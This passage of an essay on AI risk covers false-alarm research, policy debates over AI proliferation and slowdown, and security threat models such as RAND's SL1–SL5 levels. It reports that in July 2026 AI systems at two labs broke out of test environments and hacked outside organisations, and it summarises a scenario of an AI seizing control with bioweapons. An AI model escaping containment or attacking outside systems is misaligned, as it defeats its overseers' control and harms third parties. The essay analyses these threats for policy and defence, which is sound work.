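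Very high and very low rates of false alarms both led to worse decisions. The low rate probably did so because it was achieved by leaving out warnings that people needed. In an earlier version of the game, people who saw a probability just above the level at which salting was worthwhile salted the roads less often than people who saw only a temperature, apparently because a 20% chance sounded too small to act on. People might ignore a low probability of AI catastrophe for the same reason, so anyone who gives one may need to say what action it justifies.

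About three in four tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared areas with different false-alarm rates from 1986 to 2004. A one-standard-deviation increase in the rate was associated with 12 to 29% more expected deaths and 14 to 32% more injuries, other things being equal. They concluded that the National Weather Service couldn't save lives by warning more readily, because the harm from extra false alarms would cancel out the benefit of catching more tornadoes.

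Deaths are hard to misreport, but they don't show whether anyone ignored a warning. For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) surveyed people within a month of a tornado warning in their area and asked what they had done. People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have taken shelter, yet they didn't seem to know that their counties had more false alarms. Nearly two thirds of all respondents rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a scale from 1 to 10. People may have learned from experience without keeping count, or the counties may have differed in some other way. Trainor and colleagues urge caution about the result.

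They also asked people what a false alarm is. Many described a reasonable warning about a storm that then changed course, but 35% described a warning given without good reason, and a few of these said that forecasters had lied.

*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) found no such effect in four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern states. The actual false-alarm rate in a person's county didn't predict whether they reported taking protective action. People who believed false alarms were common were, if anything, slightly more likely to report it. After a false alarm, 58% expected to be more likely to listen and follow directions next time, although 44% expected to be a little more critical. Most people felt relieved and grateful, and were hardly angrier than before.

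Respondents were describing their own behaviour and may have overstated how careful they were. False alarm rates also varied little across the region. In the average respondent's county, nearly 90% of warnings were false, and about 30% of respondents lived where all of them were. If false alarms had already reduced trust in the forecasters everywhere, the surveys could not have detected it.

Together, the studies suggest that frequent false alarms probably reduce how often people respond, but by much less than in the fable of the boy who cried wolf. Victoria University of Wellington's *As communities face more frequent hazard warnings, we need better systems* (2026) goes further and reports that false alarms generally don't weaken the response of people who understand the basis for the warning well.

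Warnings about AI may lose credibility more easily than tornado warnings. Taking shelter from a tornado takes a few minutes, whereas halting AI development would mean giving up a great deal, and in the shepherd model people who must give up more to respond should require a higher probability that the warning is true. Tornadoes also strike often enough for people to see that forecasters are sometimes right, but nobody can build up a record of correct warnings about human extinction.

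### Staying silent to protect a reputation

People who worry about losing credibility may keep a danger to themselves. Caviola, Coleman and colleagues (2024), in *Crying wolf*, examined this in ten studies with 5,342 participants. In one, 397 Americans imagined being experts who saw a 5% chance of an extremely dangerous new virus appearing within three years. They could recommend spending $10 billion on a vaccine, but the money would be wasted if the virus never appeared. On a scale from 1 to 7, those who would have to warn under their own names rated their likelihood of doing so at 4.56, compared with 5.25 for those who could warn anonymously. The experimenters told both groups that decision-makers would take them seriously, so doubts about being heard shouldn't explain the gap.

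People were more reluctant to warn about unlikely dangers than likely ones. In another study, some participants read about a storm with a 1% chance of killing 100 million people, and others read about one with a 99% chance of killing a million, so expected deaths were about the same. Participants were more willing to give up a quarter of a month's income so they could warn anonymously when the storm was unlikely. Caviola and colleagues also asked 500 AI researchers to imagine warning about risks from advanced AI. The researchers expected more criticism if the risk was severe but unlikely than if it was moderate and likely.

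Their fear of blame is reasonable. Participants judged a warning less justified when the danger didn't materialise, even though the person who gave it could not have known, and a sample of judges and lawyers did the same. The situations were all imagined, and the differences were moderate. But real experts have more to lose than participants in an online study, so the studies could easily understate how many experts stay silent. Price (2022), in *Risk and Scientific Reputation*, adds that scientists who warn about new technologies may face disapproval both for holding unconventional views and for being doomsayers, while wrongly dismissing a catastrophic risk is by definition very harmful.

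People were much more willing to warn of a danger if others had already done so, but silence does the least harm when someone else will speak up. The first warning is therefore both the most valuable and the hardest to give. Letting experts warn anonymously would help, though listeners may trust them less. Stating the odds also helps, because when a danger failed to appear, people put less blame on someone who had called it unlikely but worth addressing. Experts who make a maximal assumption lose this protection too, since if they have presented a disaster as certain, they can't later point out that they gave it a 5% chance.

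### GPT-2 and the charge against AI safety advocates

Critics often cite OpenAI's language model GPT-2 as an early false alarm about AI. OpenAI announced the model in February 2019 but held back the full version because it feared people would use it to produce misinformation and spam. It released larger versions in stages and published the full model in November, after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. People now remember the episode as OpenAI calling a weak chatbot too dangerous to release.

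OpenAI had warned that GPT-2 could be misused in fairly ordinary ways, not that it could threaten humanity. It waited nine months to release the full model while it looked for signs of misuse. The delay did little harm, so it made sense even if serious misuse was unlikely. Unlike the boy who cried wolf, OpenAI gave an honest warning, though what it warned about didn't happen. Still, the episode has become a joke despite these defenses, and people who had nothing to do with the decision now have to explain it whenever they warn about a later model.

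Critics charge that AI safety advocates have issued one false warning after another. At a New York Times event in late 2024, the columnist Kevin Roose said that people were starting to discount the advocates' predictions because companies kept releasing AI systems and the world hadn't ended. One writer who supports AI safety work then publicly asked for specific predictions of catastrophe that had already failed, and received none that qualified. Fewer than 10,000 people saw the request, and many of them were sympathetic to AI safety, so the lack of examples is weak evidence. But critics have a strong incentive to quote failed predictions, and they rarely do.

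Critics who allege false alarms about AI quote proposed rules more often than predictions. In 2023 the Future Society, an AI policy non-profit, recommended strict requirements for models trained with 10²³ operations or more. Meta had already released a model above that level, Llama 2-70B, for anyone to download. A proposed rule isn't a prediction, just as a fire code doesn't predict that a particular building will burn. But the public can hardly be expected to distinguish the two when a rule's proponents justify it by the danger of catastrophe. The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose invites the same complaint, because existing models exceed its limit.

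Some critics accuse AI companies of lying about the danger of their products to impress investors. A company that sells AI does have mixed motives when it talks about the technology. But telling customers that a product might kill them would normally discourage sales, and many people who give the same warnings have nothing to sell.

Another version of the charge is that people have always expected new technology to end the world. At the same event, the investor Sarah Guo gave trains and electricity as examples. Victorian doctors worried that the jolting of trains drove passengers mad, but that is a much smaller harm than extinction. In 2008 some people feared that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole that swallowed the Earth. Physicists examined the idea and overwhelmingly rejected it, whereas AI researchers have not reached similar agreement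 that AI is safe.

Some people who expect disaster from AI also think that early alarms do damage. *The Lemoine Effect*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is named after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who drew ridicule for claiming that the company's chatbot was sentient. It argues that the most easily alarmed person always raises an AI concern too early, and that others correctly dismiss it, which makes it hard to raise again even when the technology has improved. "Always" is too strong, and Lemoine's claim was about an AI's feelings, not danger. But if the effect is real, people who assume maximal capability are especially likely to trigger it, because they will think every danger has arrived before it has.

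### Public attention and the polls of 2026

Warnings about extinction could also do harm by distracting people from problems that AI already causes. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in survey experiments with 10,800 participants, some of whom read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat. The headlines made them more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. With or without the headlines, participants worried more about present harms than about catastrophe.

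This is good evidence that one worry doesn't simply push out another in people's minds, but it doesn't show the same for a parliamentary committee with ten hours for AI or a foundation with a fixed budget. In the University of Zurich's announcement of the study, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present ones.

A warning can also fail without damaging anyone's credibility, if people hear it and do nothing. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have not produced sustained public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death and find it hard to connect the danger to their own lives. They find that concern rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. Campaigners who talk only about the most capable AI may therefore be losing support they could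 have won by talking about more immediate dangers.

In polls in the autumn of 2026, most Americans said that AI was developing too fast. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that years of alarms have led the public to ignore the subject. But the polls don't show whom people believe. Someone can say that AI is moving too fast because they fear for their job, while thinking that predictions of extinction are nonsense. Concern may also have grown because of what AI systems have done, and it might have grown faster if the early warnings had been more measured. National polls also reveal little about officials and engineers, who hear more of the warnings, remember more of the failed predictions and have more influence over what happens next. To measure credibility, pollsters would have to ask the same people every year how much they trust particular groups that warn about AI, and compare the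 answers before and after a prediction fails.

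## Effects on public policy

An engineer who overestimates an AI may waste an employer's money, but a law based on the same overestimate binds everyone, and foreign governments react to it. Officials who believe a warning about AI can't simply choose the strictest law to be safe, because some measures that would help against a superintelligence would make ordinary misuse of AI harder to deal with.

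### Keeping AI scarce or spreading it

In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if AI might escape human control, governments will want only a few organisations to have the most powerful systems, so that regulators can monitor them all. Limiting how many actors can obtain powerful AI is called nonproliferation, a term from nuclear arms control. For example, governments can restrict exports of computer chips, require a licence to build or release a model, or ban open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

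Narayanan and Kapoor worry less about uncontrollable AI than about people who use AI for their own ends, from terrorists to companies whose ordinary business practices widen inequality. The two recommend responding to these dangers with resilience, the capacity of a society or system to withstand and recover from harm, and they think this often means making powerful AI widely available. An open model could help a small hospital find the flaws in its software before criminals do, but nobody could take the model back if it turned out to be uncontrollable.

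"AI as Normal Technology" argues that nonproliferation, or limiting who can obtain powerful AI, would do harm if AI stays controllable. When many products rely on one company's model, a single flaw exposes them all, much as worms spread through computers running Windows in the 2000s. A country that counts on limiting access may also neglect its other defences, and one leaked model could then do great damage.

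The AI Futures Project doubts that governments could respond faster to a crisis if more AI were beyond their control. It suggests that sanctions on terrorists would likewise be easier to tighten in a world with a few large banks than in one with thousands of cryptocurrencies. It also says that hardly any safety group wants to ban open models while leaving companies alone. It expects companies to reach a dangerous level of capability long before open projects do, so a treaty that slowed the leading companies could reduce both kinds of danger. But if open models are months behind, a rule for the leading companies protects people only for those months, and governments must then decide about open models.

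Narayanan and Kapoor sort measures for resilience into four groups:

1. Protecting the foundations of democracy, such as a free press and fair labour markets.
2. Building the ability to respond, through research on AI risks, transparency rules, technical experts in government and international cooperation.
3. Defending against particular harms, with early warning systems, reports of incidents, and legal protection for researchers and whistleblowers.
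4. Spreading AI and the power over it, through open models, competition and several regulators instead of one.

They call the first three groups "no regret" policies because these would help however AI develops. A government with a limited budget still has to choose between, say, an early warning system and more research, but a wrong guess about AI won't make either one worthless.

The fourth group of policies would help if AI is controllable but could make a superintelligence harder to control. Narayanan and Kapoor would pursue these policies cautiously and be ready to change course. A legislature that changes its mind can merge its regulators, but it can't recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Anyone who relies on being able to change course should be much more careful about open release than about the other policies in the group.

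Narayanan and Kapoor distrust probabilities of AI catastrophe, so they favour policies that people with very different values could accept and that do no harm if the assumptions behind them are wrong. They are especially reluctant to let a state restrict people's freedom because of a belief that reasonable people reject. This is a serious objection to basing laws on the assumption that AI will be maximally capable. But a company that builds a dangerous system also imposes on everyone else its controversial belief that the system is safe.

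### What extraordinary powers cost

In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan published another essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, in reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. Thompson had argued that AI might be abnormal enough to justify barring companies from selling products the government considers too dangerous. Kapoor and Narayanan call such an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts on harms nobody has yet seen, restricts people who wouldn't cause the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. They don't rule it out, but the more of these features it has, the stronger the reasons they want for it.

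Kapoor and Narayanan mainly compare controlling AI with controlling nuclear weapons. Preventing the spread of nuclear weapons has taken an international inspectorate, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, even though a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is very hard to get. They argue that AI has no such bottleneck, since the main techniques are widely known and rivals can match the best models within months. A government determined to keep dangerous abilities scarce would therefore have to restrict chips, then open models, then paid access, and perhaps what researchers may publish. It might also have to start again with the next powerful technology.

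Critics ask people who want powers to control AI where they would stop. Anyone who assumes maximal AI capability will find this hard to answer, because if AI's capabilities have no limit, no level of control is clearly enough, and each new model is a reason to ask for more.

Governments have restricted dangerous information before. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, the first draft of a US Senate bill would have made it a crime to post any bomb-making instructions online, though the version that passed was much narrower. The federal government also restricted exports of encryption software and investigated a programmer for releasing some. Courts and later administrations undid most of those restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge an example on the other side, in which Americans accepted more FBI surveillance after terrorists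 began using dynamite. Encryption is also a favourable example for them because it mainly protects people, whereas AI can find flaws as easily for attackers as for defenders.

Instead of such powers, they would fund better security for schools, hospitals, power grids and other poorly protected systems. To guard against biological attacks, they would have makers of synthetic DNA screen orders more carefully, which would help whether or not the attacker used AI. They admit that governments have done little of this. These measures require legislatures to find money and many agencies to work together, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a few companies.

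That admission weakens their case somewhat. A fair comparison would be between the nonproliferation and the resilience that governments would actually achieve, and both might be poor. Kapoor and Narayanan also accept that a delay of a few months can be useful if defenders get new models first and use the time well. So restricting access and repairing hospitals can work together, provided the government pays for the repairs.

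### When only one AI gets stronger

People can also overestimate an AI by forgetting that other people will have AI too. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, made this criticism of the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027* in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). In the scenario's worse ending, an AI called Consensus-1 takes control of the world and kills nearly everyone in 2030 by secretly spreading biological weapons through major cities. Buterin objected that the leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly the same, even though medicine in the scenario cures cancer and ageing by 2029.

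Buterin guesses, for example, that defenders could cut the spread of airborne disease fourfold with cleaner indoor air, threefold with instant testing, and by another factor of 1.5 with mild boosts to people's immune systems, for a combined 18-fold cut. In a population without immunity, each person with measles infects about 12 to 18 others, so these measures would bring that number to one or fewer, just enough to stop an outbreak from growing. His figures are rough, and an AI could design something worse than measles. But he needs only a good chance that the attack would partly fail, since that might deter an AI that already had a lot to lose.

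Buterin acknowledges that such defences depend on three conditions. Local authorities that the leading AI doesn't control must run physical security, the AI must be unable to hack every defence at once, and it must be unable to persuade people that they needn't defend themselves. He is more hopeful about the second condition than most security experts are. If developers have AI that is very good at finding bugs, he expects them to remove nearly all the critical ones before they release their software.

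Much of the usual advice on AI safety survives without the scenario's premise. Buterin still wants to slow down the development of superintelligence, preferably through a treaty on the most advanced hardware. He also supports alignment research and rules that make AI companies more transparent. But he thinks that three other attitudes become riskier:

- Hostility to open models, because defences are least likely to work when one actor is far ahead.
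- Racing to beat China, because a large lead is itself a danger.
- Building a single dominant AI and hoping that it is well aligned, because nobody could resist it if it weren't.

He would rather "armor the sheep" than hunt down all the wolves. He calls his arguments speculative, but says the same of *AI 2027*.

Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, agreed with a surprising amount of this in his replies, posted with *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025). He accepted that hostility to open models becomes riskier and that people shouldn't assume a single dominant AI is the only way forward. He also agreed that defenders would have more room if AI took longer to develop, and that a real conflict would probably be messier than the one in his scenario.

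Armouring the sheep, or equipping potential victims to defend themselves, might be the only item on Buterin's list that Kokotajlo disagreed with. He argued that societies deal with murder by catching murderers because giving everyone body armour wouldn't be feasible. He thinks the most powerful AI systems have to be trustworthy, even if some weaker ones aren't. He also doubts that rivals would keep up, because he expects the leading companies to merge with their competitors or drive them out of business. He thinks defenders whose AI was even six months behind would probably lose. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of one another, but at least one would still need a trustworthy AI, and making it trustworthy would probably delay that company by more than three months.

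Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, answered in the same discussion that an attacker would need years to build factories and machines, so a six-month lag might be fine. Yudkowsky was less hopeful, and asked why nobody had already built an AI to talk people out of the delusions that chatbots sometimes encourage. His point about timing is fair, because companies sell new abilities before anyone has funded defences against them.

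Kokotajlo's best argument is more about trust than strength. If defenders get their air filters and security software from an AI that is secretly working against them, its help may be worthless even if it is no smarter than the attacker. But if at least one strong AI is trustworthy, the gap in capability between it and the leading AI matters a great deal, and governments can influence that gap. A planner who assumes the leading AI has unlimited power will overlook this, because under that assumption no gap is small enough for defense to work.

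### Rivals who believe the estimate

A government's estimate of AI capability also affects how it treats other countries. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) predicts that no great power will let a rival gain overwhelming superiority through AI. According to the paper, a threatened state would first spy on the rival, then secretly corrupt the rival's training runs, and then attack its data centres' cooling or power supplies. As a last resort, the state might bomb the data centres. The paper calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

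According to *Superintelligence Strategy*, a state should expect to lose its AI project if even one rival believes the project is too dangerous. An overestimate can therefore provoke an attack on a harmless project. This risk grows with the number of rivals. If five countries watched a project and each had an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it intolerable, the chance of at least one making that mistake would be about 41%.

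Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang see this danger and want states to make their projects easier to observe. They suggest inspections, agreement on how each side will respond, and perhaps AI inspectors that check a data centre without revealing its secrets. Critics doubt this will be enough. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that watching a rival's progress is harder than Hendrycks and his co-authors acknowledge. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* objects that the limits a rival must not cross are unclear and that nobody could monitor them. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) replies to critics that capable states would threaten sabotage anyway.

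Low estimates can be dangerous here too. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that the threat of sabotage deters only leaders who already believe in it, and some leader may always be unaware of it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) says that leaders who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction are less likely to start a war to prevent it, but also less likely to guard against an AI that escapes control.

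High estimates of what the winner of an AI race will gain can make leaders reckless with their own projects. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang fear that officials in an AI race would accept a 10% or higher risk of losing control, because losing to a rival would seem worse. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) therefore recommends that the United States show adversaries it won't use AI to dominate them, which might keep them from attacking.

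The United States overestimated the Soviet Union's missile force during the "missile gap" of 1957 to 1961. After the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile and launched the first satellite in 1957, American officials feared that it would soon have far more such missiles than the United States. An intelligence estimate of August 1958 said that the Soviet Union could have 100 in service in 1960 and perhaps 500 in 1961 or 1962. John F. Kennedy made the gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. In September 1961, with the help of satellite photographs, the intelligence agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, which was still more than the true number of about four.

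The 1958 estimate was mainly about what Soviet industry could build, and Soviet leaders chose to build much less. The United States sped up its own programmes, and by 1967 it had 1,054 intercontinental missiles on land and 656 missiles on submarines. The false estimate wasn't the only cause, since the Kennedy administration kept building after it learned the estimate was wrong. The build-up left the Soviet Union far behind, which was probably one reason it put missiles in Cuba in 1962. The Soviet Union later built a huge arsenal of its own.

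Overestimating a rival's AI could start a similar cycle, perhaps a faster one. Analysts could count missile launchers in satellite photographs, but a photograph of a data centre doesn't show how capable its AI is. However, the missile gap is a single case, and governments have also underestimated their rivals. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, earlier than American officials had generally expected. The better lesson is to pay for good information early. Once the satellites worked, they removed most of the uncertainty about Soviet missiles within about a year.

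### The case for preparing early

The AI Futures Project argues that governments should prepare for highly capable AI even if it is decades away. It cites problems that people wish earlier generations had tackled, such as climate change, the US federal debt, antibiotic-resistant bacteria, and housing shortages in big cities. In each case, early action would have been cheaper or more effective. These examples leave out problems that solved themselves, but they show how damaging delay can be when a remedy takes years to work.

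It also disputes Narayanan and Kapoor's view that institutions will adopt AI slowly and carefully. Hospitals may take years to approve an official tool for detecting sepsis, but one study found that 76% of doctors were already using ChatGPT to help with clinical decisions. On this argument, the least cautious users determine how fast AI spreads. In July 2025, the chatbot on the social network X began calling itself "MechaHitler" after a poorly tested update, and the company soon restored it. If AI companies use AI to speed up their own research, they won't have to wait for hospitals or regulators.

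In July 2026, the AI Futures Project turned these concerns into a proposal, *AI 2040*, subtitled "Plan A". It describes a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *AI 2040* recommends this course but doesn't predict it. Kokotajlo told Axios' *First look* (2026) that it was still good to recommend the right policy to an audience that probably wouldn't listen.

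The plan relies on controlling computer chips. Only a few companies can make the most advanced ones, so the two governments would send all new chips to data centres that both could inspect. They would also track down existing chips. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the writer Scott Alexander, who helped with the project, reports an estimate that the governments could find 98.5% of these. Producing a superintelligence with the rest would take more than a decade. Companies would publish everything they did to train new models, while customers' conversations would stay private.

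Under Plan A, both countries would raise a shared limit on AI capability in steps from the early 2030s. They would pause when AI matched the most capable people, then use billions of such systems to work on alignment. The case for safety at that stage relies on guarded data centres and monitoring by AI from other companies and countries, and doesn't assume that the systems are well aligned. Alexander says these safeguards wouldn't contain a superintelligence. Plan A therefore assumes high but not maximal capability, because its safeguards depend on the limit.

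The plan also tries to avoid concentrating power by publishing the research, which would help companies in many countries catch up with the leaders. In an August interview with Lawfare, Kokotajlo said the new computing power would create a danger if the agreement collapsed. He guessed that ten times as much computing would make AI research about three times as fast, so a hundredfold increase would speed it up roughly tenfold. The plan therefore gives both governments switches that can destroy the new data centres. As a cruder safeguard, the United States might build its centres in Mongolia and China might build its centres in Canada, where the other side could easily seize them.

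Going too slowly also has risks, and Alexander lists several. Arms agreements often fail, and he notes that the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Better chips would eventually let small groups train dangerous AI in secret, and a long delay would leave people exposed to pandemics and wars that AI might have helped prevent.

He also writes that if AI proves modest, with only a few useful inventions by the 2040s, he is wrong about everything and "none of this really matters one way or the other". This understates the plan's drawbacks. A limit that AI never reached wouldn't delay anything, but companies would still have given up their trade secrets, and two governments would have gained lasting control over the supply of chips. These drawbacks may be acceptable, but they would affect everyone who uses computers.

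Kokotajlo has regrets about the plan too. He now thinks it should have put more serious domestic regulation before the deal with China. He also takes seriously the researcher Richard Ngo's criticism that talking so much about a race with China may reinforce that race.

The events of 2026 are strong evidence against basing policy on low estimates of AI capability. *AI 2027* had forecast that AI agents would take over much of computer programming early in the year, and they did. In July, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of their test environments and hacked outside organisations, which their developers hadn't intended. By then AI was also solving some of the hardest open problems in mathematics. A government that had assumed AI would remain a passive tool would have had no plan for these developments.

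Even people known for high estimates had guessed too low in some respects. In late 2025, Kokotajlo and two of his co-authors signed a forecast with Narayanan and Kapoor that AI still wouldn't be able to discover new science independently in early 2029. Someone could defend the wording by saying that mathematics needs no laboratory, but any official who relied on the forecast was surprised within a year. Kokotajlo had also postponed his median date for AI that can do virtually everything people can, from 2028 to 2030, but by August 2026 he had moved it back to about 2028.

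None of this shows that AI has no limits. The Lawfare interviewer cited work by Kapoor and others that found AI was still poor at proposing original research. Several of Narayanan and Kapoor's recommendations also suited the July break-outs well, because such events call for incident reporting and better security for ordinary organisations. Narayanan and Kapoor wanted policies that don't depend on a forecast, and their policies held up better than the forecast did.

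### What both camps support

That forecast appeared in November 2025 in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini organised. Its authors looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find few. They all agreed that AI would be a fairly normal technology until it could do nearly everything the most capable people can, and that it would no longer be normal if such a system arrived within a decade.

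They also agreed that because nobody has solved alignment, people should treat every AI as possibly misaligned and shouldn't give it control of nuclear weapons, data centres, companies or government decisions. Developers should disclose their safety measures, and independent auditors should test models during and after training. The law should protect whistleblowers and outside researchers. The joint essay also calls for more technical expertise in government and supports the spread of AI through the economy, partly because defenders learn by using it. It asks governments to watch for any company whose AI is rapidly improving itself in secret.

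This list is valuable because officials can act on it without first deciding who is right about superintelligence. The AI Futures Project has described Narayanan and Kapoor as perhaps 75% allies and 25% opponents. But in May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that they had yet to see concrete federal action even on measures that both sides supported, such as transparency and auditing.

They still disagree about policies whose value depends heavily on how capable AI becomes. The table shows rough ratings of these policies and of the shared measures. Company rules that take effect when AI reaches a stated level of capability are one way to postpone the choice.

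| Policy | If AI becomes very capable | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency rules and independent audits | Outsiders can spot a dangerous project sooner | Outsiders still find ordinary faults, at some cost to companies |
| Incident reports and protection for whistleblowers | Governments learn from near misses, if the first failure isn't fatal | Developers fix common faults sooner |
| Technical experts in government | Officials notice when the danger grows | Officials write better everyday rules |
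| Keeping AI from controlling critical systems | It removes easy routes to power but may not stop a superintelligence | It prevents accidents but gives up some automation |
| Better security for hospitals and power grids, and screening of DNA orders | It blocks some attacks and may deter others | It gives strong protection against criminals and terrorists |
| Releasing open models | Nobody can recall a dangerous model, though rivals can keep up with the leader | Defenders get good tools and companies face more competition |
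| Licences and limits on who may build AI | They buy time, perhaps only months | They concentrate the market and give governments lasting powers |
| A verified slowdown by the United States and China | It buys years for safety research if the deal holds | It delays little, but companies lose secrets and governments control chips |
| Racing to beat China | It leaves less time for safety and may provoke sabotage | It may bring commercial gains but worsens relations |
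| Sabotaging rivals' projects | It may stop a dangerous project or start a war | It risks a war over a harmless project |

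## How security engineers limit the attacker they plan for

Officials who assume that AI has no limits can't say how much control would be enough. Security engineers also face hostile and inventive opponents, but they usually plan for a bounded adversary, an attacker with stated limits on computing power, time, access or resources. These limits let them decide when a defence is good enough.

### Writing a threat model

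Engineers set out these limits in a threat model. They list what they want to protect, write an adversary model (what the attacker wants, knows, can reach and can spend), and note which attackers they are leaving out.

For example, a small clinic protecting its patients' records might plan for a criminal gang that wants to sell them, knows which software the clinic runs, can email the staff, and will spend a few weeks and a few thousand dollars. It might also plan for a curious receptionist with a valid login. Training the staff to spot fake emails helps against the gang, and limiting each login to the records its owner needs helps against both. The clinic might leave out foreign intelligence services because it couldn't afford to stop one and has little that one would want.

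### Scoring an attack with Common Criteria

Under Common Criteria (2022), an international standard for judging the security of computer products, evaluators look for attacks that work and score how much each demands of the attacker. They give points for five things:

- time, from 0 for a day or less to 19 for more than six months
- expertise, from 0 for a layman to 8 for experts in several fields
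- knowledge of the product, from 0 for public information to 11 for closely guarded secrets
- opportunity, from 0 for unlimited access to 10 for access that is hard to get
- equipment, from 0 for standard tools to 9 for several kinds of custom-made ones

Suppose an expert (6 points) could break into a payment terminal in three weeks (4), using documents that the manufacturer shares only under a confidentiality agreement (3), a few hours with the device (1) and specialised software (4). The total is 18, which falls in the "moderate" band (14 to 19), so the manufacturer can't claim that the terminal resists moderate attackers, though it may still resist weaker ones. An attack that scores 25 points or more doesn't count against any product.

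Evaluators deliberately leave out attackers above the chosen level. FMV's *Scheme Note 22 Vulnerability Assessment*, Swedish guidance for evaluators, says that a test of resistance to basic attackers does not consider attacks that only a moderate or stronger attacker could carry out.

Within those limits, evaluators still assume the worst case. In one worked example, users choose a pass number of four to six digits, with no repeated digits and no runs such as 7654. The evaluator assumes the user picks only four digits, which leaves 5,026 possibilities. The terminal locks after six wrong guesses, but the count resets after five minutes, so an attacker can make 60 guesses an hour and will succeed in about 42 hours on average. The attack scores 1 point, which is too low for the terminal to count as resistant even to a basic attacker.

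A limit on the attacker can also make a simple defence worthwhile. If an attack takes two weeks, the owner can defeat it by changing the secret key every week, but this would be useless against an attacker with unlimited speed.

The standard states that its points are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for different products. The points also measure how hard an attack is, not how likely anyone is to try it. GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body for secure chips and devices, adds that the scoring suits smartcards better than internet-connected devices, for which remote attacks matter more than physical ones and an attack that spreads to many devices is catastrophic. It also notes that the scoring hardly considers attacks that combine several steps.

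### The attackers a nuclear plant must withstand

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission describes the attackers that every commercial nuclear plant must be able to withstand, and calls them the design basis threat. Under its regulations (10 CFR 73.1), these attackers are well trained and willing to kill or die, and they know which equipment to destroy. They carry automatic weapons and explosives, may attack in several groups by land or water, and may have help from an employee. The rule also covers vehicle bombs and cyberattacks. The commission keeps the exact numbers of attackers and weapons secret.

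Under another rule, 10 CFR 50.13, plants need no special protection against attacks by "an enemy of the United States", whether a foreign government or someone else. The commission's predecessor adopted it in 1967, during a dispute over whether a planned plant in Florida had to withstand an attack from Cuba. The rule leaves defense against enemy states to the government because a power company can hire guards but can't run an air force.

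Because the assumed attackers have limits, the commission can test whether a plant would stop them, and it stages mock assaults at each plant at least once every three years. But people who would pay for stronger defences have a reason to argue for assuming weaker attackers. In 2006 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the commission's staff had changed the assumed threat after hearing industry objections. It said this made it appear that the staff had considered what plants could reasonably defend against, and not only what terrorists could do.

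AI companies could use a similar division of labour for foreign spies, since governments have long experience of catching them. But no government has an army ready to take over if a company's defences against a superintelligence fail, so a company that leaves superintelligence out of its threat model can't assume that anyone else is dealing with it.

### Five security levels for AI models

In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the research organisation RAND (2024) applied this approach to the theft of AI models. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and a thief who copies them can run the model without restrictions. RAND defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attackers each level should usually stop.

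| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of its defences |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Logins that need more than a password |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted efforts | Outside security reviews and guarded data centres |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | Few people can reach the weights, behind two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
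| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable agencies | A network with no outside connections |

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to a military takeover. They rated how feasible each method is for each type of attacker on a scale from 1 to 5. They generally assigned each defence to the lowest security level where attackers have a realistic chance of using the method it blocks. Eight of the methods are probably feasible only for the state agencies, so a company aiming for SL3 can put off defending against those.

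The experts agreed more about amateurs and criminals than about state agencies. RAND thinks its ratings may be too low, partly because most advanced state operations never become public. Agencies can also reuse tools they already developed, so an attack may cost them much less than outsiders estimate.

In March, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published a first draft of detailed requirements for SL5, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They plan for an operation comparable to 1,000 people with skills years ahead of what is publicly known, who spend years and up to $1 billion on the attack. The most sensitive computers would sit in shielded enclosures, and staff would need intensive vetting. The draft leaves some large questions open, including whether private companies can vet people well enough without government help.

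Nevo, who led the RAND study, writes in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that no existing facility can both make full use of the most advanced AI and defend it against such operations. Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars to build. That figure covers whole data centres, so the extra cost of security must be smaller.

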